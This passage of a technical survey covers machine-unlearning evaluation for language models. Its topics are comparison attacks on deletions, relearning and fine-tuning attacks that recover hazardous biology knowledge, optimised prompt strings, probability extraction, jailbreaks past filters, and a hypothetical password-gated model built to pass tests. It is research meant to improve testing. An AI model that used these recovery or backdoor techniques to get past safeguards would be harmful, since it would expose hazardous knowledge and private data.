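These tasks are artificial and unlike anything language models are trained to do. They prove that exact retraining can't guarantee other people's privacy in general, but they don't show that ordinary models leak this much. Cohen and colleagues also tried a more familiar algorithm, k-means clustering, which groups data points around a few centres. In their simulation, an attacker deleted points one at a time and watched two centres move along a line. Whenever a deletion caused exactly one other point to switch groups, the attacker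 could calculate that point's value. This happened several times in a run.

### Definitions of deletion that guard against comparison

Most formal definitions of unlearning, including the 2015 definition by Cao and Yang that started the field, don't rule out these attacks. They require only that the result match, exactly or approximately, what retraining would have produced, and the salaries leaked even with perfect retraining.

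In 2020, Garg and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, which requires that everything other people see, before and after the deletion, look as it would have if Alice had never contributed, so that a comparison would reveal nothing about her. But Cohen and colleagues point out that this rule forbids some ordinary services. Nobody could publish an exact total, or run a public notice board where people post messages and later remove them, because others will have seen the message. An operator could satisfy the rule with a language model only if the original model had barely depended on any one person's data.

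In 2023, Chourasia and Shah proposed a definition that requires each published result, considered separately, to be reproducible without the record just deleted. Cohen and colleagues give a small example of why judging each result by itself isn't enough. A program ignores its data and publishes a random string of bits, say 1011. When Alice deletes her record, 0110, the program flips each published bit where her record has a 1, and publishes the result, 1101. Each string by itself is random and reveals nothing about her record, but anyone who has both can recover it by seeing which bits changed.

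Cohen and colleagues propose a definition, "undeleted-safe", that protects the people whose records remain. An algorithm meets it if someone with only the first published result and the deleted records could simulate all the later results. The later results therefore can't reveal anything new about anyone else. An exact total qualifies, because subtracting Alice's salary from the old total gives the new one. The median fails, because no one could have calculated the new median of €38,000 from the old median of €44,000 and the deleted salary of €60,000.

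The definition deliberately leaves Alice unprotected, so the payroll in the opening example satisfies it even though it reveals her salary. Cohen and colleagues reason that she has the right to delete her data despite the risk, as long as she makes an informed choice. That is hard in practice, since a person who asks a company to erase her data is unlikely to know who saved the earlier version. The definition also allows the first result to leak, so a developer whose original model recites private records could still meet it.

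It is also unclear how a developer could meet this requirement with a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest publishing a few noisy statistics once and then updating them using only the deleted records. This works for algorithms that depend on a modest number of sums, but they give no example of a neural network. A retrained language model's weights depend on all the remaining data, so nobody could compute them from the old model's outputs and the deleted texts.

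Some researchers have instead designed unlearning methods to resist comparison of the two models. *CRFU* (2025), for example, targets attackers who reconstruct deleted data from a model's outputs before and after unlearning. Differential privacy is the most general protection, because it limits what anyone can learn about the deleted or the retained records. Cohen and colleagues note that if a curator made the first result private enough to cover everyone who might later ask for deletion, she could ignore the requests, since the result would hardly depend on those people's data. But in experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Xue and colleagues, the noise added for privacy made the models nearly useless. A company that answered a deletion request by doing nothing would also have to persuade the person that their data had hardly affected the model.

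## One strict test for every model, or a test matched to the release

Some researchers want every claim of removal tested with access to the weights, even when customers can reach the model only through an interface. Others want testers to have only the access that real attackers will have.

The case for the strict test is that nobody can try every prompt. Deeb and Roger (2024) note in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that RMU resisted many automated attacks but failed against prompts people wrote by hand. A developer who had run only the automated attacks would have reported success.

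Hidden knowledge can also come back without any attacker. Developers often quantise a model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model costs less to run. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) quantised a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books through NPO. Its score for recalling facts from the books rose from 2.1 at full precision to 30.3 at 4 bits. A developer who tested the full-precision model and then served the 4-bit version would have restored the knowledge by accident. However, 4-bit storage did not raise the scores of models that had unlearned WMDP's biology. A text test of the 4-bit version would also have caught the problem, so this example supports testing the version that customers will use as much as testing the weights.

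Supporters of matched tests argue that a result should describe a risk someone will face. Yan and colleagues call the limits on their own attackers "conservative but realistic". *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* likewise recommends that testers anticipate how people will use the model. Deeb and Roger, who favor stricter tests, agree that removing knowledge goes further than safety requires, because knowledge that nobody can reach does no harm. But they argue that testers can't measure well how hard knowledge is to reach, and tend to overestimate it. Supporters of matched tests add that stricter removal can reduce a model's useful abilities.

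### What a pass or a failure shows

Part of the disagreement is a matter of logic. The table gives what each test result implies for attackers with different access.

| Test result | Attacker with text only | Attacker with the unlearned weights | Attacker with both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text attack succeeds | Can get the knowledge | Can get it | Can get it |
| All text attacks fail | These prompts don't work, but others might | Unknown | Unknown |
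| Text attacks fail and a weight attack succeeds | Not shown to be able to get it | Can get it | Can get it |
| Text and weight attacks all fail | No known way to get it | No known way to get it | Unknown |
| Exact retraining, so every single-model test passes | Can only guess or infer it | Can only guess or infer it | May recover it by comparing the versions |

The two sides disagree about the third row. *BLADE* (2026), for example, tests its unlearning method on TOFU with rewordings, adversarial prompts, membership inference and optimised strings of text. The method held up well against all four, but did worse once an attacker could train the model further on the forget set. Someone who wants strict tests could say from these results that BLADE hides knowledge, and someone who wants matched tests could say that it works behind an interface.

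How much a pass means depends on how thoroughly the tester searched for surviving knowledge. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined unlearned models that matched a retrained model on the wordings used during unlearning. On new wordings of the same facts, they scored on average 2.82 nats away from a model that had never learned those facts, in the direction that shows surviving knowledge. After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO and a third method that works through the training loss, 77% to 87% of the models still held the facts. The tester needed no extra access, only questions that the developer had not trained on.

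A test that attacks only the weights can also miss failures that any user could find. After Patil and colleagues edited facts out of a model, rewording the prompts still recovered a quarter of those facts. The fourth row of the table therefore requires both weight and prompt attacks.

### Do attacks on the weights predict attacks by prompt?

Testers would have a reason to use weight attacks on closed models too if the success of those attacks predicted which models would later leak through prompts. Che and colleagues looked for this link in their 65 unlearned models, using their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for prompts that nobody has invented yet. For each model, they compared the best of the five with the better of two fine-tuning attacks, one that updates all the weights and one (LoRA) that trains a small add-on.

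Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then tried a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning recovered at least as much as that attack on 60 of the 65.

These counts support using fine-tuning as a cautious upper estimate, but such an estimate can be far too high. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the best version of each of five methods. The last column is a score out of 10 for the quality of the model's longer answers.

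| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Prompts gained two points on RR and one on PB&J, while attacks on the activations or weights gained 40 on RR and 33 on PB&J. A developer choosing between RMU and RR for a closed service would have picked RMU based on the weight attacks, even though prompts recovered more from RMU than from RR.

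Gentler changes to the model were better predictors than fine-tuning on biology. The success of prompts correlated with the success of four attacks: perturbing the input embeddings, perturbing the hidden states, deleting some of the weights and fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text. Only the last two also correlated clearly with the success of the Institute's private attack. Che and colleagues also tried to predict the worst prompt attack on each model from the results of other attacks. Predictions from four prompt attacks had a correlation of 0.77 with the outcome, which rose to 0.83 when the four could include attacks on activations or weights. Including those attacks did not improve predictions of the average prompt attack.

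The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because all 65 derive from one Llama model and 64 are snapshots from eight training runs, so many are near-copies. The link also weakened on a different set of biology questions from the Institute. In a separate experiment on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation often did better than fine-tuning, so fine-tuning is not a guaranteed upper limit on what prompts can do.

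Fan and colleagues also found a link when they compared 12 unlearning methods on the same Llama model, but resistance to optimised prompts correlated more strongly with resistance to relearning on the forget set than with resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic. Che and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The disagreement may be noise, because Fan and colleagues had only 12 methods and one prompt attack, but until someone resolves it, testers can't know which weight attack better predicts resistance to prompts.

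Weight attacks can take much less computation than prompt attacks. In Che and colleagues' tests, gradient-guided prompt attacks took between 2,560 and 25,600 passes through the model, while fine-tuning attacks took 16 or fewer forward passes and the same number of backward passes. Computing the gradients for a prompt attack also requires access to a model's weights. An outsider who can only send text has to find the prompt using another model and hope that it transfers, or copy one that somebody else has published. The search therefore assumes more than text-only access, even though these are called "prompt attacks".

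### When the test teaches the answers

A tester who trains a model further may teach it the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reports three experiments on this problem.

The first experiment used Phi-1.5, which came out before the TOFU dataset and so could not have learned about its invented authors. The researchers wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author, trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose significantly. Facts about one invented person should not help with another, so the questions apparently contain patterns that give away answers. A tester who retrains an unlearned model on the retained authors could see the same rise and mistake it for recovered memory.

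The second concerned the strings that Łucki and colleagues optimised against the RMU model, which were 100 tokens long. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

and a list of the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes

1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The string could therefore hold the answers itself. Guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right, so a list of answers that reaches 55% needs only about 380 bits. But Łucki and colleagues optimised the string on fewer than ten questions, so the search had no obvious way to encode the other answers.

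To show that strings can inject knowledge, the researchers trained a small Llama model on the whole WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers. They optimised a string on that model using seven questions, then put it before the questions given to the ordinary version. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried over memorised answers, or it may have helped the ordinary model use what it already knew, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, part of the rise in score under an optimised string may have nothing to do with unlearning, so testers should run the same string on the original model and, where they can, on one that never learned the material.

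The third experiment varied how the tester reads the answer. The RMU model scored 53.9% with the optimised string when the tester took the most probable letter as its answer, but 26.3%, about the same as guessing, when it had to write the answer out. After fine-tuning, the NPO models regained the original model's accuracy when scored by letter, but not when the tester compared the probabilities of the options' full text.

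The letter scores show that some link to the right answer survives, but the written answer matters more to an attacker who wants to follow a procedure.

The researchers recommend that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add.

The objection that a test may teach the answers applies most strongly to attacks that train on the forget set itself. It is weaker against some of Che and colleagues' results. A single training step on 64 texts of non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and those texts should not contain the hazardous answers. Running the same attack on a model that had never learned the material would show whether the training taught the answers, but Che and colleagues did not have such a model.

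### Train on some facts, test on others

Deeb and Roger designed a test that makes it hard for the attack to teach the answers. The tester randomly splits the facts the developer tried to remove into two groups, T and V, then trains the unlearned model on T and measures its accuracy on V. The facts must be independent, so that knowing T does not help anyone guess V. If accuracy on V rises anyway, the answers must have been in the weights.

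One of their datasets contains questions about when events of the twentieth century happened. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn 785 such dates, and an attacker receives 628 of them. If the founding of the World Health Organization is among the other 157 events, the attacker can't work out from the 628 dates whether it happened in 1948 or 1949. But training the model on those dates may undo whatever stops it from answering questions about dates. If the model then gives the right year for the other 157 events, the developer had hidden the dates rather than removed them.

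Deeb and Roger state the goal formally. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning procedure. U has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. In other words, if the Organization had been founded in 1949 and the original training data had recorded that, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

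They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained text, and training on wrong answers. They chose settings at which accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%. Their main measure is

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) ÷ (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method. The rate does not correct for guessing, so it somewhat overstates recovery. For example, if the original model scores 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned model scores 54%, the rate is 90%, but the unlearned model has regained 29 of the original's 35 points above chance, or 83%. Most of the knowledge had survived by either measure.

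Deeb and Roger also checked that the test detects knowledge known to be present. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was right 98% of the time. They then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the stored birthdays could not have changed. Accuracy fell to 35%, and training on T raised it back to 83%.

#### The birthdays that did not come back

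The results differed for facts that Deeb and Roger had added to a model through extra training. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate for random birthdays was below 35%, close to the rate expected of a model that had never seen them. Such a model scored at most 31.2% after training on T, which would be a recovery rate of 33% if the original model scored, say, 95%. After RMU, the recovery rate stayed high.

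An earlier version of the birthday data had led them to the opposite conclusion. Roger explains in a post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, that the data mistakenly listed some names twice with different birthdays. After the correction, the attack could no longer recover the birthdays. He concluded that testers may overestimate how well unlearning works if they use invented facts they have just taught the model, as TOFU does. He also cautioned that the effect had appeared in only one dataset.

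A commenter on the post suggested that the cause was the randomness of the birthdays. They have nothing in common, so a model may store each one separately, and training on some would not bring back the rest. The test could then have missed birthdays that the model still stored. Roger answered that dates of historical events are nearly as unrelated, yet they came back as readily as biology. He finds it more persuasive that other researchers have since found ordinary fine-tuning to be shallow and easy to reverse. Both explanations remain possible.

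#### What a strict test can still miss

Deeb and Roger do not claim that passing their test proves that the facts were removed. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on the facts in T would not uncover those in V. Their method also requires facts that don't help predict each other, so it can't test whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

Another commenter argued that the test is too strict. Removing every fact about Harry Potter from a model might leave a gap of exactly the right shape, and a little training on the books might then let the model fill in the rest. Roger replied that a gap so easily filled would not reassure him, because someone misusing the model might fill it too. He worries instead that the test could be too lenient. A developer could train a model to forget hazardous facts unless the prompt contains a password, and make it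 so resistant to fine-tuning that the attack fails. The model would then pass the test with the information still in its weights. He considers such resistance unlikely, since attackers had found ways around every technique of this kind that he knew of.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) built on this design by training models on as little as 10% of the facts they had unlearned and testing them on the rest. In the worst case, accuracy exceeded 60%. To explain such results, *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) hypothesizes that current methods add one shared mechanism that blocks answers in certain contexts, and that training on any of the unlearned facts removes this mechanism for all of them. That would explain why the birthdays hidden by the second half of the layers returned together. It would also mean that an attack's success depends as much on how the developer hid the knowledge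 as on how much of it remains.

### What strict removal costs

A developer who has to pass a weight test may end up with a worse model. Critics of strict testing can cite TAR as an example. It was the only method in Che and colleagues' comparison that largely withstood fine-tuning, but it lowered the model's answer quality from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10. Fan and colleagues found that TAR did much worse than RMU on open-ended tasks. Some of TAR's resistance to fine-tuning, like its resistance to prompts, may come from the model's loss of ability.

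This damage can also distort the attack's results. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on a Zephyr model that gradient ascent had badly damaged. Accuracy on the deleted topic rose by 16.5 points, but accuracy on general questions also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%. At least part of the apparent recovery therefore came from the model regaining its general ability to answer questions. A tester who reported only the first figure would count that general improvement as leaked knowledge.

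Stronger unlearning does not always make a model safe. When Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained knowledge had dropped to 25%, training on T still recovered most of the deleted dates. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, methods that edit the weights directly made models forget facts across different wordings, but also damaged what the models should have kept. Only 3 of 820 models met all three of the paper's thresholds, although the paper attributes this more to the thresholds than to the methods.

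*RepSelect*, a paper on an unlearning method, attributes the damage to general ability and the weakness against attackers to the same cause. The directions in which hidden states vary most on the forget set are largely the same for ordinary text. Disrupting them harms general ability, and an attacker's training easily restores them. If that is right, a method that avoided these directions could be safer and less damaging.

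Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tried this. They first estimated how much of the change along one direction an attacker would reverse:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

Here σ² is the variance of the hidden states in that direction, T is the number of training steps the attacker takes and c is a constant. If c · σ² · T is 3 for a major direction, the attacker recovers 95% of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the attacker recovers 3% in the same number of steps.

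Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the major directions before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor ones. They combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes major directions from each training update, and with MLP Breaking, which trains the model's intermediate outputs on forget-set text to differ from the original model's. The table shows results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions under Deeb and Roger's test, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

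| Method | MMLU | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The best combination lost almost no general knowledge, and its accuracy after the attack stayed within seven points of random guessing. RMU lost 12 points of general knowledge, and the attack still recovered nearly everything it had removed. Most of the improvement over plain MLP Breaking came from CIR. MCU added another 5.6 points, but it hardly helped when Xiao and colleagues added it to RMU alone.

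This is the best evidence so far that a model can meet a strict standard without being ruined, but it comes from the method's own designers. The formula also suggests that an attacker with a hundred times as many steps could undo the changes in the minor directions, although Xiao and colleagues argue that the training signal there would average out. Earlier defences looked strong until researchers attacked them harder. For example, RepNoise, which adds noise to the hidden states of harmful text, resisted fine-tuning until Deeb and Roger tried many learning rates.

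### What would change each side's mind

Both sides depend on how often people who can only exchange text with a model later get knowledge that a tester could find only in its weights. Nobody has measured this well. Che and colleagues came closest with the UK AI Security Institute's private attack, but they ran it on research models and over a short period.

A better experiment would start with several families of models that had passed a thorough set of text tests. Testers would score each model's vulnerability to fine-tuning, seal the scores, and then let people spend months attacking the models through an interface with new prompts. If the models most vulnerable to fine-tuning leaked most, advocates of matched tests would have to accept that weight tests can warn of leaks in closed models too. If the scores did not predict the leaks, advocates of strict tests would lose their main argument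 for applying those tests to models whose weights stay private.

How much strict removal damages a model also matters. If outsiders attacked the combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU with every learning rate and training method they could think of and it still scored near 32%, developers could no longer object that strict removal ruins a model. If the combination failed as RepNoise did, no known approximate method would meet a demand for removal from the weights without seriously damaging the model, and a developer could meet it only by retraining without the data.

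## Closed deployment behind an interface

When a provider keeps a model's weights on its own servers, outsiders can run only the attacks that the provider's interface allows. If users see only inputs and outputs, as Dang and colleagues assume, a tester would use text-only attacks. But some providers also return token probabilities or let customers train a model further, so the right test depends on the provider, the model and sometimes a single setting.

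### Token probabilities in late 2026

OpenAI's recent models can reason before they answer, by first writing out working text. Customers choose how much of this text a model writes, and on some models they can turn reasoning off. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, customers can't request token probabilities while reasoning is on. They therefore get none from GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model on sale, or from GPT-6.1 Sol, because both always reason.

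Google has also restricted access to token probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that the Gemini interface would return the probability of each chosen token and of its top alternatives. About a year later, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, why Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities. The reply was that this was intended and that 3.x models no longer return them.

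| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently available with reasoning off |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Available with reasoning off in users' tests, with up to 20 alternatives on GPT-5.4 |
| Gemini 3.x | None, as of August 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Available, as of August 2026 |

A tester should confirm these entries by sending a request. In March 2026, Google Cloud's *GenerationConfig* listed settings for requesting probabilities but didn't name the models that support them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at first returned a server error whenever they asked for the two most likely tokens or more. It later returned 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

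A list of the 20 most likely tokens must include any token with a probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%, because 20 likelier tokens would push the total above one. A token at 1% might be missing, but a confident refusal makes it easier to find. Suppose the unlearned model gives 95% to the first word of "I don't know". The other tokens share the remaining 5%, so the list must include any token above 0.25%. "Spain" at 1% would rank sixth at worst, and an attacker with a budget of 20 candidates would need only one query.

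Reasoning takes away much of this advantage, even if an interface did return probabilities. The chance of an answer is then

P(answer) = Σᵣ P(r) · P(answer | r)

where r stands for one possible working text. If one text in a hundred leads the model to "Spain", and it then writes "Spain" almost with certainty, a single request would show a probability near 0 or near 100%. The attacker would have to repeat the question to discover the 1%.

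### What repeated questions cost

Attackers can afford to repeat a question many times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The lowest paid tier allows 500 requests a minute and the highest 15,000. The table gives the cost of a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak, assuming each request uses 50 input tokens and 200 output tokens, including reasoning.

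| Chance of a leak per reply | Replies needed | Cost | Time at 500 a minute | Time at 15,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $3 | Under a minute | About a second |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | $315 | 1 hour | 2 minutes |
| 0.0001% | About 3 million | $31,500 | 100 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 replies per question, which would cost about $2 here, so a determined customer can sample many more replies than most tests do. She would still have to recognise the right answer among 30,000 replies, which is easy if it is a password she can try but hard if it is a diagnosis. The provider might also notice someone asking the same question thousands of times.

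Some leaks may be out of reach however many times an attacker samples. With reasoning on, OpenAI's customers can't set the temperature or top-p, and a user in the GPT-5.2 thread claims that OpenAI had fixed top-p at 0.98. If that is right, the sampler never draws a token from the least likely 2% of the probability mass. Google lets customers raise the temperature to 2.0 and choose top-p. They can also ask for the model's "thoughts", which gives an attacker more text to search.

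### Recovering part of a model from its probabilities

Token probabilities can also reveal something about the weights. In the earlier logit-lens example, the output matrix had the rows (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). For any hidden state (a, b), the three logits are 2a, a + b and 2b, so the first and third always add up to twice the second. Someone who saw only the logits for many prompts would notice this rule and conclude that the hidden state holds two numbers, although the vocabulary has three words. The rule also holds for the log probabilities, because they are the logits minus a shared amount that cancels out.

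A real model might have 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary and a few thousand numbers in its hidden state. If W is the output matrix and h the hidden state, the logits are

z = W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h)

for any invertible matrix G. An outsider who collects enough complete lists of logits can therefore work out the size of the hidden state, and the output matrix up to the unknown G. In 2024, researchers recovered part of production models from their probabilities, and providers then restricted what their interfaces returned.

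This attack gives the attacker much less than weight access. It reveals the last step of the computation, while Patil and colleagues found deleted answers in the middle layers, and it doesn't let the attacker change anything. It is also mostly obsolete. Users in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* report that OpenAI's reasoning models have returned no probabilities since o1-preview, but they don't know why. A provider that still offers full lists of logits, or lets customers force chosen tokens into a short list, would still have to consider the attack.

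### Fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service lets a customer upload training examples and then use a version of the model that the provider has trained on them. The customer changes the weights without seeing them. To attempt relearning, she would upload part of the forget set and then question the resulting model. She can't use the logit lens or cancel a direction in the activations. But she can run the kind of attack that recovered the most in Che and colleagues' comparison, so in this respect she is much closer to someone who holds the weights than to an ordinary user.

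Screening uploaded training files may not stop an attacker. In Che and colleagues' tests, very brief training on harmless biology texts was often enough to undo unlearning, and a filter for hazardous content would probably accept those texts. Yan and colleagues needed more than 100 training steps on part of the forget set to undo NPO on news articles, and a filter that recognised the articles could help in that case.

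The three companies differ in what they let customers train:

- OpenAI is closing its service. OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July from those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers lose access on 6 January 2027. GPT-6 Astra doesn't support fine-tuning at all.
- Google is extending its service. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, including continuous tuning. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a second service, which trains the model by rewarding good replies.
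- Anthropic's customers can fine-tune an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs other companies' models. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* announced a preview, and AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed the model in June 2026.

A company can therefore need different tests for different models. Text attacks may be enough for GPT-6 Astra, but a claim that Google had removed something from Gemini 3.8 Flash would also need a fine-tuning test.

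#### Whether the customer or the provider goes last

In a comment on Arditi and Chughtai's post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), someone who calls the WMDP paper "our paper" says that the paper, which introduced RMU, focused mostly on attackers who fine-tune through an interface such as OpenAI's. The commenter adds that in this setting the provider can run unlearning after the customer's training.

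If the provider unlearns before the customer trains the model, her training can bring the knowledge back, and she can then question the restored model. If the provider unlearns afterwards, her training may have strengthened the knowledge, but she can't train again without triggering another round of unlearning. Retraining an unlearned model therefore doesn't test the second case. A tester should instead train the original model as a hostile customer would, run the unlearning method on the result and then attack it with text.

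Unlearning last has drawbacks. The provider has to repeat the edit for every customer's model and after every further round of training. The edit may also damage the skill the customer paid to add, especially if that skill is close to the forbidden topic. A hostile customer could try to train the model to discuss the topic in a form the edit doesn't cover. The model that forgot a fact in Romanized Hindi and kept it in the native script suggests this could work, but it would need testing.

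Google deploys a tuned model from the last checkpoint of its training. If it serves that checkpoint unchanged, the customer's tuning is the final change to the model, and an unlearned base model would be vulnerable to relearning.

Arditi and Chughtai's attack, which removed one direction throughout the RMU model, requires access to the weights. The RMU team later pointed out in a comment that their paper had acknowledged and measured this weakness. The attack doesn't refute the team's claim about fine-tuning customers, who can't edit activations, but it does mean that a provider shouldn't cite RMU's success behind an interface as evidence about a stolen model.

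### Copies that a removal doesn't reach

Editing the main model does not change existing copies. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), the service makes a separate copy of the base model for each customer and trains that copy. If Anthropic later removed a fact from Claude 3 Haiku, copies made before the edit would still contain it. A tester who questioned only the main model would report success while some customers could still get the answer.

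OpenAI keeps tuned models running until it retires their base model. A user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote in May 2026 that customers could tune only the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, so someone who tunes either model on 5 January can use the result for only nine days.

Older versions also stay available for a time. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. On 11 June 2026, it announced that GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. If a provider handled an unlearned model the same way, customers could query the original and its replacement side by side for half a year. OpenAI's policy allows faster retirement when safety or compliance requires it, and a provider that unlearns for either reason should use such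 an exception.

An attacker who compared GPT-5 with GPT-6.1 Sol would learn little about any one deletion, because the models differ in so many other ways. The risk is greater when an attacker can compare two versions of the same model that differ only in the deletion.

### When a filter is enough

A provider can also leave the knowledge in the weights and keep it from reaching customers by adding an instruction to the prompt, filtering questions or replies, or training the model to refuse. In the comments on Arditi and Chughtai's post, one of the two compares refusal to a classifier in front of a model that still has the capability, and a jailbreak to a prompt that gets past the classifier. On this view, unlearning should leave the model unable to answer even when a jailbreak succeeds.

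For customers who can only exchange text with the model, that difference doesn't matter unless someone finds a way around the filter. A filter leaves the model's other abilities intact, and the provider can correct it within hours of a report, whereas a new edit to the weights needs training and fresh tests. The provider can also see the questions and look for people who are probing the same topic.

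The filter has to withstand the same text attacks as an unlearned model, including attempts to change the form of the answer. A filter that looks for the digits of a phone number will miss a reply that spells the number in words. Refusals can also reveal what the provider wanted to hide, as the hospital example showed, so testers should check whether they point to a particular person.

A filter works only where the provider has installed it. Customers can also reach GPT-6 Astra through Amazon Bedrock, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page, so a filter that ran only on OpenAI's own servers would not cover them. An instruction in ChatGPT's prompt would not affect developers who write their own prompts. Refusal training changes the weights, so it applies wherever the model runs, but further training can weaken it. The tester therefore has to repeat the attacks on every route customers use to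 reach the model.

A provider may need the filter only until it replaces the model. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* describes periodic retraining of the base model as one practical way to withdraw data. Counting from the date in its version name, 7 August 2025, GPT-5 will have run for about 16 months when OpenAI shuts it down. A filter could cover a period that long if the provider left the data out of the next model. If the provider collects the data from the web again, the next model will need a filter too.

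### If the weights get out

Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its filters or prompt instructions. That includes a thief, an employee with access to the file, and possibly the staff of another company that hosts the weights. The provider can't patch a stolen copy or cut off its user.

A provider also can't choose when its weights are stolen, and it may not find out. A company that plans to publish its weights can leave the strict test until just before release, but one that fears theft has to run it before deployment, because a later result would come too late to change anything.

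Current unlearning methods would often give little protection if the weights were stolen. In Che and colleagues' comparison, attacks on the weights brought most of the models back almost to the original model's score, so a thief could often recover nearly the same model with some extra work. A provider worried about theft would gain more by guarding the weights well, or by training without the dangerous material, than by replacing a working filter with an approximate edit to the model.

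How much theft matters also depends on what the provider removed. People who steal a powerful model probably want its abilities, so hazardous knowledge is an obvious target. Few would steal one to find a person's old address, but if the thief published the model, anyone who looked for the address could find it.

### Choosing the test

The baseline for a closed model should be an attack through the interface, using the most revealing settings that any customer can choose. The tester should read token probabilities if the interface returns them, and otherwise sample many replies, basing the number of samples on what an attacker would plausibly spend. If the attacker can check whether a guess at a secret is correct, $300 per question is a modest budget. The tester should put the same questions to a model that never learned the material, to allow for correct guesses. She should also ask harmless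 questions that contain words from the forget set, since Dang and colleagues found that these can break an unlearned model. The tests should include the version that customers will use, with its filters, tools and level of precision.

Some circumstances call for more:

| Circumstance | Additional test |
|---|---|
| Customers can fine-tune the model | Train it through the service, on harmless related text and on part of the forget set, then repeat the text attacks |
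| Tuned copies or older versions are still in service | Repeat the text attacks on each, and compare the versions |
| The provider says that the knowledge is gone from the model | Attack the weights as well as the interface |
| The provider plans to publish the weights or hand them to another company | Attack the weights before they leave |
| A stolen copy could cause serious harm | Attack the weights before deployment |

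The provider already has the weights and the original model, so it can easily run every test in the table. If the text attacks fail and an attack on the weights succeeds, it can still offer the model through the interface, but it shouldn't claim to have removed the knowledge. The result of the weight attack then estimates what the provider would lose if someone stole the weights, which can help it decide how much to spend on protecting them.

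## Open-weight release

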